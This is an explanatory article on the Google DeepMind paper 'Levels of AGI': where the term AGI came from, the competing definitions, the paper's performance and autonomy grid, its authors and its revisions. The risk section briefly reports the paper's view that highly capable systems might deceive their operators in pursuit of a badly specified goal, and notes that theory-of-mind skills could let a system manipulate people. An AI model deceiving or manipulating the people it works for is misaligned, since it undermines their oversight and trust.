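# The "Levels of AGI" paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues: origins, authors and publication history

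## What the paper proposes and why AGI lacked an agreed definition

"Levels of AGI" is a scheme for grading artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how well they do tasks and how many kinds of task they can do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, posted the scheme in November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) wrote *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* to give researchers and regulators a common language for comparing systems and judging their risks. To operationalize a concept is to define it so that people can measure it.

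"Levels of AGI" examines the strengths and faults of nine existing definitions of AGI, draws six principles from the comparison and uses them to build a grid of levels. It contains no experiments. Morris and her colleagues thought the effort worthwhile because AI companies already named AGI as their goal, forecasters made predictions about it, and some researchers used it to mark the point where extreme risks begin.

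### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a nanotechnology conference. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each upset the military balance between states, because any country that fell behind in an automated arms build-up could lose within days. Gubrud used the term in the abstract and defined it in the full paper as covering systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

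Morris and colleagues class Gubrud's definition as an analogy to the brain. They object that AI need not work like a brain, since the networks behind today's language models succeed without learning as humans do. This objection is only partly fair to Gubrud, who went on to write that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious", and that what mattered was whether they could replace people at jobs like running a mine or planning a battle. Morris and colleagues do not quote that passage, although it is very close to the first of their own principles.

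Computer scientists got the term from a different source. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for a better title and that Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so", while Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001. The book appeared in 2005. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

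The new name caught on partly as a protest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and wanted to return it to its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the word as "a pejorative" that made everyone else's research look trivial. In both accounts, people used the term to say what kind of work they valued, which they could do without setting a threshold for what counted as AGI.

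### The disagreement in 2023

The lack of a threshold began to matter when large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could attempt almost any task a person could type out. Whether AGI was decades away or had already arrived now depended heavily on the definition. Three of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues examined show how much people disagreed.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took AGI to mean highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", though principles the company published in 2026 dwell less on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Morris and colleagues like that the definition focuses on results and uses economic value as a measure. But they object that some abilities most people would call intelligent, such as artistic creativity or emotional insight, have no clear economic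 value. They also argue that the definition implies deployment, because a system produces economic value only when it is used, and law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use. This second objection is weaker, because OpenAI's wording could also cover a system that outperforms humans at paid work in a trial but is never put on the market.

Legg's definition, which Goertzel also used, is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It leaves out physical work and includes no economic criterion. Morris and colleagues asked which tasks and which people it refers to. Legg's later usage shows why those questions were needed. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims for AI, quotes a post in which Legg takes AGI to mean "better than typical human performance" on "virtually all" such tasks. Marcus called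 this "a subtle redefinition". Doing what people typically do is a different standard from doing nearly all of it better than they typically do, and a system could meet one years before the other.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stood at the far end of the debate, arguing in October 2023 that AGI had already arrived. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they took generality to be the key property and found it in the chatbots of the day, which could handle a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and media and could pick up a new task from a description or a few examples. They conceded that the models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but compared them to the ENIAC of 1945, which historians still count as the first general-purpose computer even though it was far slower and less reliable than modern machines. Within about a week, Marcus (2023) responded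 in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placing the essay in a long line of "breathless predictions".

Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but also want to measure performance. They argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet general in a useful sense. They disagree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly about whether reliability belongs to the definition of AGI or is an improvement that comes later. They also disagree about the facts, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that the models already performed "competently" at nearly any information task with a measurable result, whereas Morris and colleagues saw competence in only a few areas.

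The other six definitions were Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, Searle's strong AI, Gubrud's comparison with the brain, Murray Shanahan's system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, Marcus's "flexible and general" intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman's "artificial capable intelligence". Marcus proposed five trial tasks, including cooking in a stranger's kitchen. Suleyman's test was whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months.

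### Six principles

From these nine Morris and colleagues drew six requirements for any definition of AGI:

1. It should concern capabilities, not processes, because observers can measure what a machine does far more easily than whether it thinks or is conscious.
2. It should include both generality and performance, because a system that attempts everything and gets much of it wrong has breadth without being dependable.
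3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Robotics lags behind other abilities, whereas metacognition (learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help) is what lets a system cope with tasks its designers never planned for.
4. It should look at potential, not deployment, because legal and social obstacles to releasing a system are no evidence about what the system can do.
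5. It should rest on tasks that people value in real life, a property called ecological validity, because tests that are easy to automate can miss the skills anyone cares about.
6. It should describe a path instead of one endpoint, because levels make it possible to discuss progress and policy along the way, as the standard levels of driving automation did for self-driving cars.

The exclusion of physical tasks is the most open to challenge. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. On that account, physical tasks were left out because computers were bad at them, and the idea of general intelligence doesn't require their exclusion. But Morris and colleagues count physical skill as adding to a system's generality, and they allow that learning some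 cognitive tasks may require a body.

### The grid

The grid sorts AI systems by six levels of performance and two degrees of generality. Narrow systems handle one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the paper.

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
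|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | human workers organised through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Competent AGI: none at the time |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: none at the time |
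| 4: Virtuoso (later Exceptional) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Virtuoso AGI: none at the time |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: none at the time |

From Level 2 upwards, "Levels of AGI" compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, not the median of everybody alive. This settles which people to use for the comparison, which Legg's definition did not specify. Level 5 has no percentile, and a general system at that level might also do things no person can do, such as talking with animals.

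A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it performs better on some. Formally, a system is at level N if it meets the threshold for N on at least a share p of the tasks in some set T. This lets Morris and colleagues place rival definitions of AGI on the same grid. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging, Legg's at Competent and OpenAI's at Level 4. They think Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term, and that reaching it may bring rapid social change.

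Morris and her colleagues call their placement of actual systems in the cells approximate. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but keep it out of Level 4 because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. By their own rule, however, they should compare it with people who *can* draw, which is a much harder test. They also suspect that the system is only Competent in ordinary use, since few users know how to write a good prompt, and they conclude that tests should approximate performance in use. This is in tension with their fourth principle, which is to judge potential.

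Alongside the grid, "Levels of AGI" proposes a separate scale of autonomy, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. At Level 0 a human does everything. At higher levels the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks (Level 1), a consultant that acts when a person calls on it (Level 2), an equal collaborator (Level 3), an expert that leads while a human guides (Level 4), or a fully autonomous agent (Level 5). Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving test will still require the candidate to steer even when cars can drive themselves anywhere. Each step brings its own risks, such as loss of skill when people rely on AI tools, or misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and concentrated power when agents are fully autonomous.

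### Rating the chatbots of September 2023

As a worked example, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. They judged these models Competent at short essays and simple coding, meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult. On most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy, they judged them Emerging. Because the overall rating depends on performance on most tasks, they classified the models as Emerging AGI, which would change only when the models reached the Competent level on a broader set of tasks. They wanted developers to publish the full range of ratings in each model's documentation, so that nobody would mistake skill at writing essays for general competence.

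This rating was the authors' estimate, since there was no agreed test for it. It dates from 2023 and does not describe today's systems, which are far more capable. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a later commentary in *Nature* in which four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science concluded that, by reasonable standards, artificial systems with general intelligence now exist.

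### What the paper leaves undecided

In an interview with Scientific American, Morris called the scheme "a very practical, empirical definition". That description fits the performance thresholds better than the generality column. The thresholds specify which people a system is compared with, but Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the set T, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. Legg's definition also left the tasks unspecified.

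Morris and colleagues also don't fix the share p. They first write that a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark at some level can, for practical purposes, be treated as having that level of generality. A few lines later they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably short of 100, because individual humans are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. A system that passed 60 percent of the tasks would meet only the first standard. They argue that it is simpler to show that a system falls short, because testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

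Morris and her colleagues offer no benchmark in "Levels of AGI" because, they write, the job is too complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They instead say a good benchmark would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding, creativity and the learning of new skills, and would include open-ended tasks that human judges may have to mark. Testers would keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. The paper leaves open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, perhaps including AI tools, and the answer could shift every percentile in the grid. Scientific American noted another gap, the lack of any method for establishing the human skill levels against which to compare a machine. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks for such comparisons was still "an active area of research".

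## Who wrote the 2023 preprint and what they drew on

### When they wrote it

Morris submitted "Levels of AGI" to the preprint server arXiv on 4 November 2023, and dates in the text suggest that she and her colleagues wrote much of it in the two months before. The rating of the chatbots includes the phrase "as of this writing in September 2023". Morris and colleagues also noted when they visited twelve of their web sources, all on 12 or 20 October. On 12 October they looked at OpenAI's charter, the company pages of OpenAI and Anthropic, posts by Legg and Marcus, and the standard for driving automation, which they used in the introduction, the definitions and the principles. On 20 October they looked at pages for Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Watson, which are examples in the grid, and at a marketplace for prompts and a new safety policy from Anthropic.

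The September date can't apply to everything, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, the source of the ninth definition, came out in October 2023. Either the authors added that case study in October or they knew the argument before the essay appeared. They may have known it from Agüera y Arcas, who also worked at Google and whom they thank for discussions.

In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind was a London company Google had bought in 2014, and Google Brain was a research team based mainly in California. The authors rated the chatbots about five months after the merger.

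### The eight authors

The version published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024 lists the authors at three offices.

| Author | Office | Field or role around 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Ringel Morris | Seattle | how people interact with AI systems |
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | Mountain View | machine learning theory and generative models |
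| Noah Fiedel | Mountain View | large language models, including Google's PaLM |
| Tris Warkentin | Mountain View | product management for language models |
| Allan Dafoe | London | AI governance and extreme risks |
| Aleksandra Faust | Mountain View | reinforcement learning and robotics |
| Clement Farabet | London | research management, after running AI infrastructure at Nvidia |
| Shane Legg | London | co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist |

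Although the paper carries DeepMind's name, most of the group came from Google Research, the division that contained Brain: Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel, Warkentin and Faust. Dafoe and Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had worked at DeepMind before the merger.

The spellings above follow the paper's ICML record and are safer for searching. The September 2025 revision misprints two of the names as "Tris Wartkentin" and "Clement Farbaret".

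CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence* called Legg and Morris "the duo behind" the paper and left out the other six authors. They were the most publicly visible of the eight, and Morris is the first author and the contact for correspondence, but that doesn't establish how the group divided the work. The 2025 revision has acknowledgements and a statement on the paper's likely impact, but no list of individual contributions.

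Morris's field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. This is an unusual background for the lead author of a paper on AGI. Her papers listed with The Gradient Podcast's *Meredith Ringel Morris* (2024) include work on tabletop computers for groups, a tool for searching the web together, and an AI-assisted email program for adults with dyslexia. Her background helps to explain why "Levels of AGI" spends about a quarter of its main text on how people and AI systems share work.

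Legg had been writing about machine intelligence for much longer. His doctoral dissertation at the University of Lugano, *Machine Super Intelligence*, dates from 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He was still chief AGI scientist when Hannah Fry interviewed him for Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025. Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

### Why they wrote it

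Morris (2024) wrote in *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that if you asked 100 AI experts what they meant by AGI, you would probably get "100 related but different definitions". She worried that without common terms, researchers and policymakers would find it hard to discuss how far AI had come or what risks it posed.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how to measure progress towards AGI concretely. Legg said this was hard because AGI "by its definition is about generality" and it is much easier to construct a test for one specific thing. He then defined AGI much as he does in the paper's list of definitions, adding that such a machine might also be able to do more than people typically can. The percentile thresholds in "Levels of AGI" help with the easier part of this problem, measuring performance on a given task, but the authors left the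 most undecided about generality, which Legg thought was the hard part.

Morris also wanted to make a case for her own field. Her summary ends by stressing that companies should invest in research on human-AI interaction "in tandem with model improvements". Morris and colleagues argue in the paper that model builders make AI abilities overlap more and more with human ones, while interaction researchers make sure that the systems extend what humans can do. They call the second goal "intelligence augmentation", an idea they trace to Douglas Engelbart's 1962 work. Morris (2025) returned to the theme in the magazine *ACM Interactions*, arguing that as AGI approaches, her field has a critical role in making AI "useful to and usable by people", almost the same words as in the 2023 paper but in a different order.

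In "Levels of AGI", Morris and her colleagues wanted people to agree on what they were measuring, and left decisions about what to build or release to others. CXOToday, which mentions that Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review had spoken to Legg and Morris, reported that the classification would help humanity decide collectively about the final frontier of AGI, a more ambitious purpose than any stated in the paper.

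### Earlier work by the authors

Several ideas in "Levels of AGI" have clear precedents in its authors' research. Citations show where an idea came from, but not who wrote the passage that uses it.

Legg supplied one of the nine definitions, and the grid draws a good deal on it. The third of the six principles leaves out physical tasks, as his definition does, and the grid's comparison with skilled adults settles whom to measure machines against, which he had left open. Morris and colleagues also place his definition at Competent AGI, the level they treat as the usual meaning of the term. This is defensible because Legg and Goertzel did much to popularise the term among computer scientists, but readers should know that Legg is a co-author of the paper.

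**Dafoe's** research shaped the paper's discussion of risk. In 2019 he and Remco Zwetsloot argued that people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents miss a third kind, which they called structural. Structural risks come from how a technology changes the circumstances in which people, companies or states act. They can lead to harm even if every machine works properly and nobody intends harm. For example, a country that fears falling behind in AI may take chances it would otherwise avoid.

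Morris and colleagues use a version of this division (misuse, alignment and structural risks) to suggest how risks change from level to level. Below Expert AGI, they expect most risks to come from what people do with the systems, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, job loss and economic disruption become serious structural risks because machines could replace people in one industry after another. Some older risks would shrink, since a more capable system makes fewer mistakes. They expect many concerns about human extinction or similar catastrophes to arise at Level 4 and above, where a system that outperforms its operators at most things might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If systems advance through the levels faster than regulators and diplomats can respond, the first country to reach superintelligence could gain a large military advantage.

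These are predictions, and the authors say that each level still needs a fuller analysis. They only partly address the problem that a system's rating depends on how it does on *most* tasks, while a single strong skill can be enough to cause harm. They acknowledge that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter, and give the example of one that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. Such a system could still be only Emerging AGI overall, so someone who judged danger by the general rating alone would miss the risk.

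Dafoe was also the last-named author of a 2023 paper led by Toby Shevlane on testing models for extreme risks. Morris and colleagues cite it for the idea that such risks may begin with AGI. They also discuss the related question of whether a test for AGI should include dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or doing advanced biochemistry. They lean towards including them, because most of these abilities also have good uses and testers can examine them in a sealed environment without releasing the system. The argument against is that a public test would give malicious developers a target to train towards, and Morris and colleagues offer no solution to that.

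**Morris's** earlier work is most visible in the passages on autonomy. Earlier in 2023, she had written *The Design Space of Generative Models* with Carrie Cai, Jess Holbrook, Chinmay Kulkarni and Michael Terry. "Levels of AGI" cites it for the idea that designers and users choose how people interact with an AI system. A second paper, which Terry led and Morris co-wrote, appeared in November 2023. It divides the problem of aligning an interactive system into three parts: telling it what to do, agreeing on how it should do it, and checking the result. "Levels of AGI" lists the same three parts as areas that need better interfaces.

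"Levels of AGI" also drew, to a lesser extent, on two of its authors' earlier work on testing. **Faust** had co-written a study of personality tests given to language models, which the paper cites when warning that a psychological test designed for humans may not measure the same thing in a machine. **Sohl-Dickstein** had helped to organise BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, which the paper names as one existing source that a future AGI test might draw on.

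### Driving, teleoperation and biosafety

Morris and colleagues took the idea of numbered levels from the Levels of Driving Automation, a standard published by SAE International, an engineering association. Like both of their scales, it has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A Level 0 car has no driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver can stop supervising but must take over when asked. At Level 5, the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

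The analogy is loose because the SAE levels describe how a person and a car divide the driving, and don't rank the car against human drivers. A Level 2 car may keep to its lane better than most people and still be Level 2, because the driver has to watch the road. The scale of autonomy in "Levels of AGI" is therefore the closer counterpart, although the authors cite SAE to justify the levels of performance. They do separate performance from autonomy when they discuss cars. They write that a Level 5 self-driving car would probably be a Level 4 or 5 narrow system on their grid, but that its owner might still prefer to drive for pleasure, or switch the automation off when bad weather obstructs the sensors.

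There was a much older model for autonomy. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, William Verplank and a colleague presented research on undersea teleoperators, machines that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation had ten steps, starting with the human making every decision. In the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves, or gives the human a limited time to veto it. At the top, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Sheridan later developed the approach with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens.

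Morris and colleagues say that these earlier scales focus on the computer, because they measure how much control a designer gives it. Their own levels describe how people and AI work together, with names like Consultant and Collaborator. They also link each level to the capabilities that make it practical. Using AI as a consultant becomes likely with either an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one. The general system can be weaker overall because its abilities are uneven, so it may still be strong at the task someone needs. Full autonomy becomes likely only with general systems at Level 4 or 5. Even then, Morris and colleagues assume that an autonomous agent knows when to consult a human, so skill at tasks is not enough.

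Despite this difference, the two scales have nearly the same endpoints: a human doing everything and a machine acting alone. Sheridan's steps in between are more exact, since an engineer can check whether a system waits for approval, while it is harder to say when a consultant has become a collaborator. The newer scale is better suited to open-ended work, where a programmer might ask a model for one function in the morning and plan a whole project with it in the afternoon. But it classifies a way of using the system, which can change from hour to hour.

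The authors cite Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on interface design, in support of their approach. Shneiderman argues that a system can be highly automated and still leave people with a great deal of control, which the authors call compatible with their view. His argument fits their claim that capability doesn't dictate autonomy, but it fits their autonomy scale less well. Each step up the scale gives the AI a larger role relative to the human, so a system with both high automation and high human control has no obvious place on it.

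In September 2023, while the authors were working, Anthropic published a third scale in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts AI systems into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic modelled these on biosafety levels, which set the precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level lists dangerous abilities and the measures for containing or releasing a system that has them. The leading systems of the time were at the second level.

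Morris and colleagues describe Anthropic's policy as concurrent with their work, so it wasn't a model for the grid. Anthropic's levels set requirements for a company, whereas a rating of Competent or Expert AGI has no consequences. The authors suggested connecting the two schemes by adding the abilities Anthropic watches for to a future AGI test. A test result could then show both how capable a system was and which precautions it called for.

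### The people they thanked

In the acknowledgements, the authors first thank Google DeepMind's "PAGI team" for its support, without spelling out the abbreviation. They then thank seven people for discussions: Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Dileep George, Geoffrey Irving, Murray Shanahan, Ben Shneiderman, Michael Terry and Martin Wattenberg. The reference list includes work by at least six of the seven. Wattenberg and Terry had written with Morris, and Irving had co-written a 2021 paper on aligning language systems, which the authors cite when they warn against judging an AI only by the money it makes.

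Legg, Shanahan and Agüera y Arcas had each proposed one of the nine definitions, and each either helped write the paper or discussed it with the authors. A fourth definition came from Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis but had since left.

The evidence is mixed on whether these connections affected the assessments. Morris and colleagues praise Shanahan's definition for including the ability to learn and list no weakness in it. They find at least one problem with Legg's definition and several with OpenAI's. But they reject Agüera y Arcas's main conclusion, that AGI had already arrived.

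The authors were also rating their employer's products. Google systems appear at every level from 1 to 5: Bard at Emerging, Google Assistant at Competent, the image generator Imagen at Expert, AlphaGo at Level 4 and AlphaFold at Superhuman. Some of these placements are easy to defend. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, and Bard was rated no higher than its competitors ChatGPT and Llama 2. Imagen's rating is harder to check because it was not based on a test of skilled artists.

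## How the text changed between 2023 and 2025

Morris and her colleagues have released five versions of "Levels of AGI" on arXiv and one in the ICML proceedings. The title, the name of one level and several passages changed between versions. The September 2025 version has the same percentile thresholds and six principles as the January 2024 version, except that one principle is worded differently.

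### The versions

| Text | Date | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv version 1 | 4 November 2023 | first public text |
| arXiv version 2 | 5 January 2024 | references and clarifications after feedback; Google's Gemini in the grid |
| arXiv version 3 | 22 May 2024 | first upload after ICML announced its decisions |
| arXiv version 4 | 5 June 2024 | last upload before the conference |
| ICML proceedings | 21–27 July 2024, Vienna | "Position:" in the title; volume 235 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, pages 36308 to 36321 |
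| arXiv version 5 | 24 September 2025 | Level 4 renamed from Virtuoso to Exceptional |

The submission history confirms that Morris and colleagues uploaded version 5 on 24 September 2025. It also shows that the file shrank from 434 to 85 kilobytes between versions 2 and 3, which suggests that the authors replaced the preprint with the conference text in May 2024.

### The change of title

The 2023 preprint was titled *Levels of AGI: Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The title became *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* in the ICML version, and the proceedings put "Position:" in front of it. In a comment on the arXiv record, Morris and colleagues say they changed the title because of ICML's 2024 requirements for position papers. They included this comment with version 5 in 2025, but version 4 already had the new title.

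People often mix up the two titles because arXiv shows a paper's current title next to the date of its first submission. Hugging Face's page for the paper, for instance, has the new title above "Published on Nov 4, 2023". Google Research's page for *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) combines the new title with the old year and the preprint's abstract. A reference to the preprint should use the title with the colon and the year 2023, and a reference to the conference paper should use the title with "Position:" and the year 2024.

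In a later edition of its rules, ICML asks that position paper titles "state the position" and begin with "Position:". With that prefix, the original title would have had two colons, which is probably why the authors replaced one with "for". The new title still names a subject without stating a position on it.

### Version 2 and Gemini

Version 2 came out two months after version 1 and added references and clarifications in response to feedback. It also added Gemini, Google's new family of models, to the Emerging AGI cell of the grid, which already listed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. Gemini can't have been in version 1, because Morris and colleagues cite Google's December 2023 announcement of it, which came after that version.

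Morris and her colleagues did not add a separate assessment of Gemini. The passage that rates the chatbots skill by skill is still dated September 2023, three months before Gemini was announced. Gemini's placement in the grid is approximate, as all the placements are, and the authors had had less time to become familiar with it than with ChatGPT, Bard or Llama 2.

### ICML's track for position papers

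ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, first had a separate track for position papers in 2024. The track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), wrote in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* that the goal was to draw attention to papers that stimulate productive and civil discussion of timely topics. The suggested topics included the concerns of the AGI safety community. In January 2024 Wagstaff published six criteria: a clear position, support for it, the importance of the topic, its potential to start a useful discussion, clear writing, and attention to earlier work. Papers that reported new research without arguing a position had to be submitted to the main track.

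"Levels of AGI" suited the new track better than the main track, where ICML required "novel results", either theoretical or empirical. One of Wagstaff's examples of a position was a recommendation to change how researchers conduct and evaluate their work. Morris and colleagues make such a recommendation in their introduction, where they say that AI researchers should think explicitly about what they mean by AGI and try to quantify performance, generality and autonomy.

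Reviewers of ICML position papers first judged whether the paper took a position. They then scored its support, significance, discussion, presentation and context from 1 to 4, and the paper overall from 1 to 10. ICML told them not to comment on whether they agreed with the position. Acceptance therefore means that the reviewers found the case well enough argued and worth discussing, but not necessarily that they agreed with the 50th percentile as the threshold for Competent or with ChatGPT's placement at Emerging.

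Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers were not supposed to know each other's identities. ICML aimed for three reviews of each paper, allowed authors to post preprints, and asked reviewers not to search for the authors' names. Some reviewers may well have recognised "Levels of AGI". By the deadline of 1 February 2024, it had been online for three months with its eight authors named, and Hugging Face had featured it as its top paper of the day.

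ICML (2024) reported 75 position papers and more than 2,600 main-track papers in the programme. The main-track acceptance rate was 27.5 percent, and the organisers had expected a similar rate for position papers. Authors learned the decisions on 2 May, 20 days before Morris uploaded version 3.

### What the authors cut for the conference

ICML allowed eight pages of main text at submission and nine in the final version, not counting references and appendices. The main text of version 2 runs to thirteen pages, though in a roomier layout. Morris and her colleagues therefore had good reason to shorten even passages they still agreed with.

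Morris and her colleagues removed the introduction's remark that 100 AI experts would give 100 different definitions of AGI. The cut did not weaken the argument, because the nine definitions that follow show the disagreement with real examples.

Morris and colleagues also shortened the abstract. In version 2, they hoped the framework would be useful in the way the levels of driving automation had been. In the later abstract, they say only that it provides "a common language", and they no longer list examples of the six principles. The comparison with driving is still in the body of the paper, in the case for having levels and in the discussion of autonomy. Removing the comparison with an established industry standard from the abstract is an improvement, since the driving levels measure something different.

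The conference version also dropped a footnote on the term "AGI", which was a greater loss. In it, Morris and colleagues acknowledged that the term was controversial and that some researchers preferred "General AI", "Human-Level AI" or just "AI". They defended "AGI" on the grounds that technologists and the public already used it, so it helped people communicate clearly. They also sympathized with the criticism that phrases like "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" make computers sound human. The levels would work equally well under another name, but Morris and colleagues wanted to give the field a shared vocabulary, and the footnote explained why they chose its central term.

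### What they added

The heading of the third principle gained the words "but not Physical". This clarifies the principle without changing it, since version 2 already left physical tasks out of the requirements in the text under the heading and used the phrase "rather than physical" in the conclusion. The 2025 revision still uses the old short name, "Cognitive and Metacognitive Tasks", in its section on testing.

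The most important addition to the argument is a paragraph on metacognition. Version 2 already called learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help "key prerequisites" for generality. The new paragraph says an AGI benchmark should test for both, and adds a third ability, theory of mind, which means modelling other minds.

Morris and colleagues give a reason for each of the three:

- Learning new skills lets a system handle uses its developers did not plan for, and it requires choosing a suitable way of learning.
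- Knowing when to ask for help depends on knowing one's limits. Testers can measure part of this as calibration, or how accurately a model predicts its performance on a task beforehand and judges it afterwards. A well-calibrated model that expects to solve nine problems out of ten will solve about nine.
- Modelling other minds matters because an AI has to understand its users before it can do what they want. The authors call this "a necessary component of alignment".

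Some of the support comes from psychological research published in 1987 and 2006, which version 2 did not cite.

This changes what an AGI test is for. The first ability mainly concerns generality, but the authors justify the other two largely by the need for AI systems to work properly with people. A benchmark that followed their advice would measure how capable a system was and, to some extent, whether it had the skills that alignment requires.

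Those skills don't guarantee good behaviour. A system that can tell what a person believes is also better equipped to manipulate that person, so a high score on a theory of mind test could be reassuring or worrying, depending on how the system uses the skill. "Levels of AGI" recommends testing theory of mind and discusses testing for dangerous abilities such as deception, but it doesn't connect the two.

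The new paragraph also doesn't settle whether a system must pass the metacognitive tasks to earn a rating. If passing most of the tasks is enough, a system could fail every metacognitive one and still earn the rating, even though the third principle treats those abilities as prerequisites. A minimum score on the metacognitive tasks would solve this, but "Levels of AGI" doesn't propose one.

Morris and colleagues added a paragraph at the end of the paper saying they hope the framework will prove "adaptable and scalable", since ways of defining and measuring progress towards AGI might change. Version 2 contained a narrower form of this idea in a footnote, where they suggested that research into the inner workings of neural networks might one day make it possible to measure a system's processes as well as its abilities, and that such measures might matter to future definitions of AGI.

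The new ending makes the proposal slightly less definite, as does a small change elsewhere in the conclusion. Version 2 describes six principles that "we believe are necessary" for a clear definition, and the later text omits those words. Flexibility is sensible in such a fast-moving field, but it makes ratings harder to compare over time. If the definition of a level changes, two systems rated Competent in different years may have met different standards, so raters need to specify which version of the scale they used.

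The last addition was an impact statement, in which ICML required every paper to discuss its possible ethical and social consequences. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work raised no unusual issues could copy a standard two-sentence text. Its inclusion therefore doesn't show that the authors had become more worried about AGI since the preprint, which already discussed risk at length.

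### The 2025 revision

In version 5, the authors renamed Level 4 from Virtuoso to Exceptional. A footnote explains the change and cites a 2025 paper on AGI safety by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The new name appears in the grid, the table of autonomy levels, the discussion of risk and the conclusion. The level's definition and its examples of narrow AI did not change.

"Virtuoso AGI" in the peer-reviewed conference paper and "Exceptional AGI" in the 2025 revision are the same level. Writers who use the newer term should cite the revision, because the conference paper does not contain it.

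Version 5 keeps the paper's earlier assessments of AI systems. The chatbot ratings still date from September 2023, although the rated models were two years old by then. Every cell for general AI from Competent upwards is still marked "not yet achieved". In the autonomy table, Morris and colleagues still describe autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Their example of a system just short of Level 4 is still DALL-E 2.

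The discussion of risk also dates from 2023. "Levels of AGI" still describes the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as concurrent work and treats the policy's ratings as current. None of this is evidence of what Morris and her colleagues thought about the AI systems of September 2025, and the revision is not a finding that Competent AGI did not exist at that date. The revision also keeps version 2's misspelling of Douglas Engelbart's surname as "Englebart".

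## Whether the paper's terms became a shared vocabulary

Morris and colleagues wanted shared, measurable definitions for five purposes, which they list in their introduction:
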